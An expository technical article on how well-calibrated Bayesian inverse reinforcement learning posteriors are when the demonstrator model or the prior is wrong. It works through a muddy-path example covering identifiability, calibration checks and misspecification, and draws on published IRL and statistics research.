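# Calibration of Bayesian reward inference when the model of the demonstrator or the prior is wrong

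## How demonstrations become a distribution over rewards, and what calibration means for it

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer, usually a computer program, watches a demonstrator make choices and returns a probability distribution over reward functions, which assign a number to each state or action to represent what the demonstrator wants. The wider field of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by any method, goes back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robot navigation, route-finding in Google Maps and cars in real traffic among IRL's applications, though the systems that work at that scale generally produce a single best guess at the reward. The Bayesian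 version keeps a whole distribution because many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well and demonstrations are usually few.

A distribution over rewards is worth the extra work only if its probabilities are reliable. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), who work with medical records in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the distribution so that they can imitate clinicians cautiously and find situations the records do not cover. A method is no help with either if it puts 95% probability on a range of rewards and that range misses the true reward half the time. Such a method is overconfident. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies.

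### From choices to a posterior

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in some state, such as a square on a map, and picks an action. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is below 1. The optimal Q-value, Q(s, a; R), is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the best policy under reward function R.

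In IRL the observer knows all of this except R, and sometimes the dynamics. The formulation that most Bayesian work still uses dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each observed action as noisy evidence about R. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and not merely exploring, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so that the actions are independent of one another once R is fixed. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its Q-value:

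P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R)), where b runs over all the available actions.

This rule is Boltzmann rationality, the commonest demonstrator model. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions: at β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at large β the best action wins almost every time. Multiplying the terms for all observed actions gives the likelihood of the demonstrations D, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior, P(R), which encodes what the observer thought about rewards beforehand:

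P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The left-hand side is the reward posterior. Ramachandran and Amir combine the denominators of the Boltzmann rule into one normalising constant. Later papers write them out, which matters because each denominator depends on R.

Both the prior and the likelihood are modeling choices. For the prior, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when the observer knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian one when most states probably matter little, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goal states. For the likelihood, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a model that scores whole trajectories by their total reward and another in which the expert acts rationally apart from occasional slips. Each would give a different posterior from the same demonstrations.

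Except in a few special cases, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Its normalising constant is an integral over every candidate reward function, and finding the likelihood of even one candidate requires solving the planning problem for that reward to get its Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir therefore drew samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, steps between neighbouring reward functions and accepts or rejects each step by comparing posterior densities, so the constant cancels. It re-plans only when a step changes the optimal policy. That works for small problems, but Chan and van der Schaar point out that with neural networks one round of planning can take hours, and a sampler needs thousands of rounds. Their own method fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and ties it to a single estimate of the Q-values. According to Bajgar and colleagues in the 2026 paper, the resulting spread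 is much smaller than the true posterior's. So approximate computation can make a reward posterior too narrow even when the model of the demonstrator is correct.

### The muddy path

For example, a walker can take two routes to work. The shortcut crosses mud, which gives the walker a reward of −w. The observer does not know w. The paved detour takes d extra steps, each with a known reward of −1. Nothing later depends on the choice, so the two Q-values are −w and −d, plus a shared term that cancels in the log-odds. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of the detour (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the shortcut's) are β(w − d).

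Let d = 2 and β = 1, and let the prior on w be flat. Suppose the walker takes the detour on 73 of 100 mornings. The observed odds are 73 to 27, and their logarithm is 0.995, or about 1. This gives w − 2 ≈ 1, so the posterior mean of w is about 3.

The posterior's width depends on how much each choice reveals about w. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the information per choice is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the detour. Here that is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197. A hundred choices therefore give 19.7, and the standard deviation is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from roughly 2.6 to 3.5. Choices are most informative when the two options are about equally likely. A walker who takes the detour 99 times in 100 reveals mostly that w is large. If all hundred choices were detours, the flat prior would give no proper posterior,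 because larger values of w would always fit better.

It matters that the step penalty is known. If it were unknown too, raising the penalty for the mud and the total penalty for the two extra steps by the same amount would change no choice on this path, so we could not tell the two rewards apart however many mornings we observed. Such a change to the reward is called an unidentifiable direction.

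### Four meanings of "calibrated"

Calibration of the interval from 2.6 to 3.5 can mean at least four things, and a posterior can be calibrated in one sense but not in another.

**Prior-averaged coverage** is the share of intervals that contain the true w when w is drawn from the prior. It can be estimated by repeatedly drawing w, simulating a hundred choices by the Boltzmann rule, and checking whether the resulting 95% interval contains w. For an exact posterior, this coverage equals the stated 95%. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (Harris and Breheny, 2025) gives a short proof, which averages first over the parameter values that could have produced a given data set and then over data sets. For each data set the interval holds 95% of the posterior by construction, so the overall average is also 95%. The proof requires that the likelihood match the process behind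 the data and that the true values follow the prior. A flat prior over an unlimited range cannot be sampled from, but *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* extends the result to it by treating it as the limit of ever wider uniform priors.

**Fixed-reward coverage.** This is how often the interval contains a particular walker's w when w is held fixed and the hundred mornings are rerun many times. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that a credible interval treats the data as fixed and the parameter as uncertain, whereas this test fixes the parameter and lets the interval vary with the data. In general, Bayesian intervals are not guaranteed to reach their stated coverage in this test. Harris and Breheny illustrate this with a single normal measurement with standard deviation 1 and a normal prior of the same width centred on 0. The 80%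 interval has exactly 80% coverage averaged over the prior, but the coverage works out at about 93% when the true value is 0 and about 43% when it is 2. For the walker, a normal prior on w centred on 2 with standard deviation 0.2 carries about as much information as a hundred choices. Under that prior, the 80% interval would contain a true w of 2.4 only about four times in ten. For a machine built to serve one person, fixed-reward coverage probably matters more than the average, since the intervals fail for people with unusual preferences.

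**Predictive calibration** concerns the demonstrator's next action. If the observer forecasts a detour with probability 73%, the demonstrator should take a detour after about 73% of such forecasts. This is the easiest of the four readings to check on a real person, because it requires only more behaviour, not access to the true reward.

**Performance calibration** concerns regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best policy under the true reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) sample rewards from the posterior, compute a proposed policy's regret under each, and report a high percentile, with a margin for the finite number of samples, as an upper bound. They measure accuracy as the share of trials in which the bound exceeds the true regret. Accuracy depends heavily on β. When a simulated demonstrator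 acted at random on a fifth of its moves, the bounds seldom failed for β above 1 and up to 10, but at β = 50 they often fell below the true regret because the inference treated slips as deliberate choices. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a related guarantee. Its method selects which demonstrations to request, and the paper bounds the expected number needed before the learned policy is, with high probability, close to the best one.

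Predictive calibration can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the walker's true β is 0.5, so the walker is less consistent than the observer assumes, and the true mud penalty w is 4. The log-odds of the detour are 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, as before. The walker still takes the detour on about 73% of mornings, so the observer's forecast of 73% is right as long as the choice stays the same. But the observer, who assumes β = 1, still infers w = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the estimate is more than four standard deviations from the true value.

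Fixed-reward coverage at w = 4 is therefore close to zero. Averaging over many walkers does not fix this, because under this error the estimate tends to be half as far from 2 as the true w, so only walkers whose w is near 2 stay covered. Statements about the robot's performance are also wrong. Suppose a robot chooses the walker's route on a day when the detour takes 3.5 extra steps. The posterior puts about 98% probability on w being below 3.5, so the robot picks the mud with apparently little risk, and the walker, whose true w is 4, loses 0.5.

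This happens because the choices depend on w only through the product β(w − d), so an observer who gets the product right forecasts the choices correctly even if its factors are wrong. But the forecasts stay right only at the old d. With a detour of 3.5 steps, the walker would take it on 56% of mornings, while the observer would forecast about 38%. Some experimenters already check rewards and forecasts separately, such as Bajgar and colleagues (2026), who report coverage of both the true reward and the expert's action probabilities.

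### Calibrated, accurate and useful

These properties are separate from how close the posterior is to the truth. A posterior centred 0.1 away from the true w with a standard deviation of 0.01 is accurate enough for most purposes but badly overconfident. A posterior can also be calibrated but too wide to act on.

In the extreme case, a program ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior, yet its prior-averaged coverage is perfect. Suppose the prior on w is uniform from 0 to 10. The program's central 90% interval always runs from 0.5 to 9.5, whether the walker took 73 detours or 3, and it contains the true w for 90% of walkers drawn from that prior. Its fixed-reward coverage is 100% for a walker with w = 3 and zero for a walker with w = 9.8. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) describes returning the prior as a realistic failure for approximate methods, and one that the usual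 calibration test misses.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced that test, simulation-based calibration, in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It draws a true value from the prior, simulates data, runs the inference, and records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. Over many runs, a correct program produces every rank equally often. Too many extreme ranks mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many middle ranks mean they are too wide. A program that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes, because the true value and the samples then come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, explain that the test misses this error because of the quantity being ranked. If the test also ranks the values by how probable each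 makes the observed data, the program fails, since the true w usually makes the walker's choices more probable than a random draw from the prior does.

Brown and Niekum faced the same problem with regret. A method that always gives a huge bound is always accurate, so they also measured tightness. In one comparison, an older guarantee that does not use a reward posterior bounded regret at about 143 after a single demonstration. Regret in those grid worlds cannot exceed 10, given the reward scaling and a discount factor of 0.9, so the guarantee was true but uninformative. The comparable bound from the posterior was about 0.94, and bounds of that kind held in 98% of trials.

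Talts and colleagues say that their simulation procedure validates only the computation, a limit that matters more for reward inference than for most statistics. It does not guarantee that the posterior covers the truth for any single data set, or that the model is rich enough to contain the truth. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the first problem by checking the inference conditional on the observed data. The second problem remains because the simulated demonstrator comes from the observer's own model and is always Boltzmann-rational with the assumed β. Modrák and colleagues recommend also checking the model's predictions against real data, which for the walker would mean comparing forecast and actual detours. However, the observer with the wrong β passes that check too as long as d stays at 2.

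## What demonstrations cannot settle, and what the posterior does there

The observer in the last example assumed the wrong β. Even if the walker is Boltzmann-rational, the observer knows β, and the computer calculates the posterior exactly, the observer cannot learn some parts of the reward from any number of demonstrations. For those parts the posterior matches the prior, and a reader cannot tell from the posterior's shape which parts they are.

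### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

For a given environment, discount factor and demonstrator model, two reward functions belong to the same equivalence class if the model assigns every action the same probability in every state under both. Demonstrations cannot distinguish them, because every demonstration is equally likely under both. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, divide the space of rewards in this way and ask which changes to a reward function keep it in the same class.

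Potential shaping (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) changes when reward arrives by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because each later state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Every Q-value in state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s). This leaves the choice probabilities under the Boltzmann rule unchanged, because they depend only on differences between Q-values.

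Redistribution over successor states applies when an action can lead to more than one state. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another does not change behaviour as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Outcomes with probability zero can have any reward.

Scaling multiplies the whole reward function by a positive constant. A demonstrator who always picks the best action behaves the same afterwards. A Boltzmann demonstrator does not, because larger differences between Q-values make its choices more consistent, so an observer who knows β can recover the scale. (To an observer who does not know β, a doubled reward looks the same as a doubled β.)

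Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove which of these changes leave each kind of demonstrator's behaviour the same. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with a known β, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, who maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Many more rewards fit the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. The observer can assign any value to each state, and a reward function still fits as long as the demonstrator's preferred actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. If the demonstrator also always takes the same one of two equally good routes, its behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal.

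Earlier work had described parts of this ambiguity. In 2000, Ng and Russell covered optimal demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state. In 2021, Cao and others covered maximum-entropy demonstrators and rewards that depend on the state and the action, and Kim and others covered particular classes of task. Skalse and colleagues added the Boltzmann demonstrator and let the reward depend on the next state, which introduces redistribution.

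The walker on the muddy path makes only one choice each morning, so Boltzmann and maximum-entropy walkers behave identically, and observing them on enough mornings would determine w exactly. An optimal walker's choices reveal much less. If d = 2 and the walker always takes the detour, we learn only that w is at least 2, so values of 2.1 and 200 fit equally well.

In larger environments the classes have many dimensions. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function of state and action consists of 100 numbers. Potential shaping can use a different value of Φ for each of the 20 states, so Boltzmann behaviour determines only 80 dimensions of the reward. The prior has to supply the other 20.

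### Inside a class, the posterior is the prior

Write a reward function as a pair (c, z), where c is its class and z is its position within the class. The likelihood depends on c alone, so

P(c, z | D) ∝ P(D | c) × P(c) × P(z | c).

Conditioning on c removes the first two factors and leaves

P(z | c, D) = P(z | c).

Demonstrations shift probability between classes, but however many we observe, the probability within each class stays divided among its members as it was in the prior. The overall distribution of z can still change, because it averages P(z | c) over the classes, but only if z and c were dependent in the prior.

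Econometricians encountered the same problem in models whose parameters the data only partly determine. In 1998 Dale Poirier analysed Bayesian updating in such models. In 2012 Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide compared credible sets with the identified set, which contains all the parameter values that would fit unlimited data. They showed that in large samples the credible sets leave out part of the identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

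In the simple case of the optimal walker, suppose the prior on w is uniform from 0 to 10 and the walker takes the two-step detour every morning. The posterior is then uniform from 2 to 10, and its central 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 9.8 however long the observer watches. A walker with w = 9.9 behaves the same way, so the interval never contains that walker's true w. The uniform prior is also not neutral, because it puts half of the posterior probability above 6, whereas a prior uniform in the logarithm of w, with the same upper limit, would put half above about 4.5. The walker's choices at d = 2 do not favour either prior over the other.

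Most calibration tests cannot detect a bad prior on z. Simulation-based calibration and prior-averaged coverage both draw the true rewards from that same prior, so an exact posterior passes. Forecasts of the demonstrator's choices depend only on the class, so they can be perfect even when the prior on z is bad. Fixed-reward coverage can detect the problem. If the prior makes z independent of c, every data set gives the same interval for z, so for any given demonstrator the interval either always or never contains the true z.

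### An unknown reward for getting home

Suppose the walker makes the same choice on the way home from work, and arriving home brings an unknown reward G. Both routes end at home, so the Q-values are G − w and G − d, and the log-odds of the detour are still β(w − d), which does not depend on G. Adding G amounts to potential shaping with Φ = −G in every state except home, where Φ is 0. This example ignores discounting. With γ below 1, the change that leaves behaviour the same would add G on arrival and (1 − γ)G on every earlier step, so the demonstrations would still leave one direction of the reward undetermined, but a slightly different one.

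Suppose that β = 1, d = 2 and the walker takes the detour on 73 of 100 evenings. The posterior for w again has a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The posterior for G depends on the prior. The table compares three normal priors on G, all centred on 0. In the correlated case, the prior on w is also normal and centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Prior on G | Posterior mean of G | Standard deviation of G after 100 evenings | After 10,000 evenings |
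|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10, independent of w | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, independent of w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation 10, correlation 0.8 with w | 2.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Over the same 10,000 evenings, the standard deviation of w falls to about 0.02.

With the wide independent prior, the posterior for G stays as wide as it began, which correctly reflects that the demonstrations carry no information about G. With the narrow prior, G looks better known than w after a hundred evenings, although all of that precision came from the prior.

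The correlated prior is the least obvious of the three. Once the choices have determined w, the variance of G falls from 100 to 100 × (1 − 0.8²) = 36, and its mean moves to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. This inference is sound if people who hate mud value home more, and to the degree the prior assumes. If they do not, observing more evenings on this path will not expose the mistake. G = 16 lies inside the prior's 95% interval (−19.6 to 19.6) but outside the posterior's (about −9.4 to 14.2), even though a walker with G = 16 would make the same choices as one with any other G.

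### Constraints that do the work of data

Raising the correlation to 1 would shrink the standard deviation of G to 0.23, the same as w's. A hard constraint on the reward has the same effect. Many IRL methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as mud, steps and home, and fix the sum or the norm of the weights to remove the arbitrary scale. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with rewards directly and require them to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Without a rule like this, their assumption that each demonstrator is at most ε worse than the best would have no fixed meaning. The rule does not affect the best policy, because shifting and rescaling a reward function into that form leaves its best policies unchanged.

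For the walker, the known β and the known step penalty of 1 already fix the scale. Suppose a program still forces the weights for mud, a step and home to add up to 10. The walker's choices put w near 3, so G must be near 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, with a standard deviation of 0.23. With a total of 20, G would be near 16, with the same standard deviation. Either estimate could be mistaken for a finding about the walker, but the difference between them comes only from the total the programmer chose.

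A restricted set of features can also narrow the posterior on G. If the program has no feature for home, it treats G as exactly 0. If a single "comfort" weight sets both the penalty for mud and a reward twice as large for home, then w of about 3 yields G of about 6 with a standard deviation of 0.46. The computation is exact in each case, so this narrowing is separate from the kind approximate inference causes.

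As Skalse and colleagues note, researchers have commonly responded to ambiguity by adding assumptions until the data identify a single reward. These assumptions are sometimes justified. Skalse and Abate note that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, no two of them differ by redistribution alone, and that if a reward function is nonzero on only one transition, potential shaping cannot turn it into another such function. These restrictions help only when the true reward satisfies them and the algorithm searches only among rewards that do. If the true reward satisfies them with probability 1 − δ, any guarantee that relies on them holds with at least that probability, so adopting them amounts to a claim about how people's rewards are distributed. Skalse and Abate also show that a fixed rule for choosing one reward from each class does not make insufficient data sufficient for a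 task. The prior in Bayesian IRL is a softer version of such a rule.

### Where the ambiguity does no harm

None of this affects a robot that only has to choose between the same two routes for the walker. G adds the same amount to both, so it changes neither which route is better nor the loss from choosing the worse one. A regret bound of the kind Brown and Niekum compute is therefore the same under all three priors on G. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational or maximises entropy, every reward in the true reward's class ranks all policies in the same order, provided that the transition dynamics and the discount factor do not change.

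The guarantee is weaker for optimal demonstrators. If their behaviour includes every equally good action, it settles which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare. Suppose a walker always takes the pavement, never the mud or a flooded underpass. An observer who assumes the walker is optimal can confidently recommend the pavement, but can't tell which of the other two to suggest when the pavement closes.

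### New options and new dynamics

Now suppose three robots, each with a different prior, have watched the same hundred evenings, and each can also offer the walker a room near work for the night, with a reward that the observer knows to be 0. Going home along the pavement is worth G − 2. Under the wide independent prior, the robot expects −2 from going home and books the room, but its posterior gives a 42% probability that going home was better and an expected loss of about 3.1 from staying, which is reason enough to ask first. Under the narrow prior, the robot books the room and its posterior shows no apparent risk, yet a walker whose true G is 15 loses 13 every night. Under the correlated prior, going home is worth 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 on average, so the robot sends the walker home.

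Changes to the transition dynamics can do as much damage as new options. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid whose edges wrap around. The floor is slippery during the demonstrations, so a demonstrator who moves right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other three moves slip in the same way. To put numbers on their example, suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing in any of the three squares to the right, −1 for any of the three to the left, and 0 for the other two. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right, 2 for each of the two diagonal squares on the right, the opposite values on the left, and 0 for the other two. On the slippery floor, moving right gives an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Moving left gives −1 and moving up or down gives 0, so no demonstration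 on that floor can distinguish the two functions. Once the floor dries, the robot should move right under the first function and left under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies in a given environment, with a maximum of 1. If the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, every reward function has counterparts in its class at a distance of essentially 1. A tiny change to the discount factor does the same in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

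In the discounting case, suppose a demonstrator can go from a start to a goal either directly or through a middle state. We add γX to the reward for reaching the middle state, where γ is the demonstrator's discount factor, and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel when discounted at the demonstrator's γ. But if that γ is 0.95 and the robot uses 0.9, the robot's discounted return for the route through the middle rises by 0.05X. X can be arbitrarily large, so the worst case is unlimited.

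A Bayesian observer does not weigh all values of X equally, however. If the prior on X has a standard deviation of 1, the route's value changes by about 0.05, which will seldom affect a decision. If the standard deviation is 100, the change is about 5. The theorems therefore show that the success of inferred rewards in new settings depends on the prior in a way that the demonstrations cannot check, not that inferred rewards usually fail there. On the slippery grid, for example, the posterior odds between the two rewards equal the prior odds however many demonstrations the observer sees.

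### Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment

Observing a different choice gives information about G, which more evenings on the same path would not. Suppose we offer the walker the room on evenings when the pavement is the only way home. The log-odds of going home are then β(G − 2), and a walker with G = 3 goes home about 73% of the time. After 100 such evenings, a flat prior yields a standard deviation of about 0.23 for G. Even with the misplaced prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior moves towards 3, though slowly. It peaks at about 0.5 after 100 evenings and about 2.1 after 1,000, whereas on the original path its peak would have stayed at 0.

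Adding a second walker to the old path is less useful. If the second walker has the same reward and differs only in β, the equivalence classes are the same and G remains undetermined. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect demonstrators in one environment without assuming the Boltzmann rule. Each demonstrator has a declared limit, ε, on how far it falls short of the best policy, and their method keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and they prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. If it spends half its time on such pairs and the earlier demonstrators covered 20 others, the set shrinks for any ε below 0.5/20 = 0.025. A constant reward always stays in the set because it makes every policy equally good, so Kim and colleagues need further rules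 to pick a useful reward.

A change of dynamics can remove ambiguity more directly if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Such a reward can include potential shaping only as an average over the states an action may lead to, so which reward changes leave behaviour the same depends on the transition probabilities. Demonstrations in two environments then leave open only the changes that affect behaviour in neither. (If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behaviour the same under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same.) Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier researchers had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough when the expert maximises entropy, and they ask which environments to choose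 when demonstrations are expensive.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximises entropy with a known degree of randomness. For each environment they calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each direction of the weights. For the walker with β = 1, this sensitivity is p(1 − p) in the direction of w and zero in the direction of G. The learner cycles through the available environments until its estimate is good enough to guide the search, then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about poorly known directions. They prove that the learned reward's worst loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the environments can reveal together,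 not on how many environments there are.

In their maze experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with the same three goals. When it skipped the initial cycling, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling alone achieved with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal walled off, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward.

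Another experiment used small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. The ten environments in each evenly varied training set differed to a similar degree, while the unevenly varied sets had some environments that were close to others and some outliers.

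| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycling | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL from a single environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions from a single environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the single-environment rows, the inferred reward did worse on both training sets than copying the behaviour, even though transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. This fits the theory, since demonstrations in one environment give no information about some directions of the reward. When the set of environments was evenly varied, using several mattered much more than choosing them carefully, but the choice became important when the set was uneven. The test conditions were favourable, because the experts were simulations that followed the assumed model exactly, in environments small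 enough to solve without approximation.

Even then, more demonstrations may not remove all the error. If a new environment depends on directions of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, the bound that Villin and colleagues prove has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term grows with the square of an upper limit on the size of the reward weights. Their method uses confidence sets and no prior, but the learner still has to assume this limit before seeing any demonstrations, much as the observer had to assume a standard deviation for G.

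## Why a wrong demonstrator model gives a narrow posterior around the wrong reward

A wrong demonstrator model causes errors even in the parts of the reward that demonstrations can identify. The posterior over those parts narrows at its usual rate, but around the wrong value.

### Updating when every candidate is wrong

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate gains or loses probability only relative to the other candidates, according to how probable each makes the data. If all of them are wrong, the probability goes to the least wrong. The measure of wrongness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P₀ be the distribution that really produces the data and P_θ the distribution that the model predicts for the parameter value θ. Then

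KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = Σ_x P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / P_θ(x)], where x runs over all possible observations.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true process and a candidate is the average amount, per observation, by which the data's log-probability under the true process exceeds its log-probability under the candidate. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Over n independent observations, the log-likelihood ratio between two candidates is about n times the difference between their divergences, so the odds against the candidate with the larger divergence grow exponentially with n.

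Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and that it need not settle within that set. Suppose a walker with w = 2 takes each route half the time, and the observer's prior allows only w = 1 or w = 3, with β = 1. Both values are equally far from the truth. The log of the likelihood ratio between them equals the number of detours minus the number of shortcuts, which drifts up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. After 10,000 mornings this difference is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, so the observer is all but certain of one value, but which one is a matter of chance.

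This cannot happen if w can take any value in a range. The log-likelihood of the walker's choices is concave in w, so it has at most one peak. For such models, Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves that if the log of the prior is also concave, the posterior becomes approximately normal around the closest parameter value, whether or not the model is right.

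The width of that normal distribution can also be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that in smooth models the posterior variance is about 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. V measures how sharply the assumed model separates the closest value from its neighbours. The estimate's variance from one data set to the next is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of a single observation's log-likelihood. The two variances agree when the model is right, because J then equals V. In their example, the model assumes normal data with variance 1, but the true variance is σ². A 95% credible interval for the mean then contains the true mean only about 49% of the time if σ is 3, and almost always if σ is well below 1.

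In the muddy path example, suppose the observer is right that β = 1 and w = 3, but the walker picks a route each Monday and keeps to it all week. A hundred mornings then contain only 20 separate decisions. The observer treats them as 100, so the reported interval is too narrow by a factor of √5, and its real coverage is about 62%. The estimate still tends towards 3, because this type of error distorts only the interval's width, whereas a wrong β moves the centre.

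### The walker with the wrong β

The 73 detours came from a walker with β = 0.5 and w = 4, but the observer assumes β = 1 and estimates w as 3 ± 0.44. Under the observer's model, w = 3 predicts a detour on 73.1% of mornings, which is the walker's actual rate, so its KL divergence is zero. The true value, w = 4, predicts 88%, and its divergence is 0.083 per morning. The likelihood ratio in favour of the false value is roughly 4,000 to 1 after a hundred mornings and more than ten million to 1 after two hundred.

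The interval is a valid 95% confidence interval for 3, the penalty that would make a walker with β = 1 behave like this. An observer who assumed the correct β would instead report 4 ± 0.88. More generally, log-odds of 1 at d = 2 give an estimate of 2 + 1/β with a standard deviation of 0.23/β, so overestimating the walker's consistency shrinks the estimate's distance from 2 and the interval's width by the same factor. Underestimating it also gives a wrong estimate, since assuming β = 0.25 would give 6.

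The false value also depends on the length of the detour. For this walker, the observer's estimate settles at 2 + d/2, which is 3 when the detour takes two steps, 3.75 when it takes 3.5 and 5 when it takes 6. The same mistake about the same person can therefore make the mud seem less or more unpleasant than it is. If the observer watches half the mornings at d = 2 and half at d = 3.5, no single w fits both rates, and the estimate settles at about 3.44. Kleijn and van der Vaart's formula then gives a true spread only 6% larger than the posterior's, but after 1,000 mornings the true w lies eight standard deviations from the estimate, so correcting the posterior's width would barely help.

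### Why preferences suffer more than forecasts

The observer forecast the walker's choices correctly at d = 2 and still got the reward wrong. An AI Alignment Forum post by Steinhardt and Evans argues that this is a general hazard of IRL. Nobody observes people's values directly, so an algorithm trained only to predict recorded actions can compensate for a mistake about the person by inferring the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe several mistakes an observer might make.

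The observer may be wrong about which actions are available. If the observer thinks a person could have done something that was in fact impossible, the person seems to dislike doing it. Suppose a walker takes the detour on all 100 mornings because the muddy shortcut is fenced off, and the observer does not know about the fence. With β = 1 and a uniform prior on w from 0 to 10, the posterior puts about 97.5% of its probability on w above 6, although the detours are no evidence about w. The observer may also misjudge what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels the blow as a choice already assumes an answer to a contentious question about how the blow relates to the pilot's values.

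Ignoring the limits of the demonstrator's information has a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If the walker on the muddy path believes that the detour takes one step when it takes two, the log-odds of the detour are β(w − 1), and an observer who uses d = 2 will overestimate w by exactly 1. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, from which an algorithm might infer that resetting passwords is the goal.

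Long-term plans cause a different problem, because a model with the wrong reward may predict behaviour better than one with the right reward. Their example is a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Suppose one theory holds that the person enjoys boring tasks, and gives each day's boring work a probability of 0.99 and the switch on day 100 a probability of 0.01. Suppose a rival theory has the true goal and predicts the switch with probability 0.99, but models the person's planning a little crudely, so it gives each day of work a probability of only 0.9. From equal prior odds, the posterior then favours the false theory by more than 120 to 1. It favours the true goal only if the rival theory gives each day's work a probability above about 0.945.

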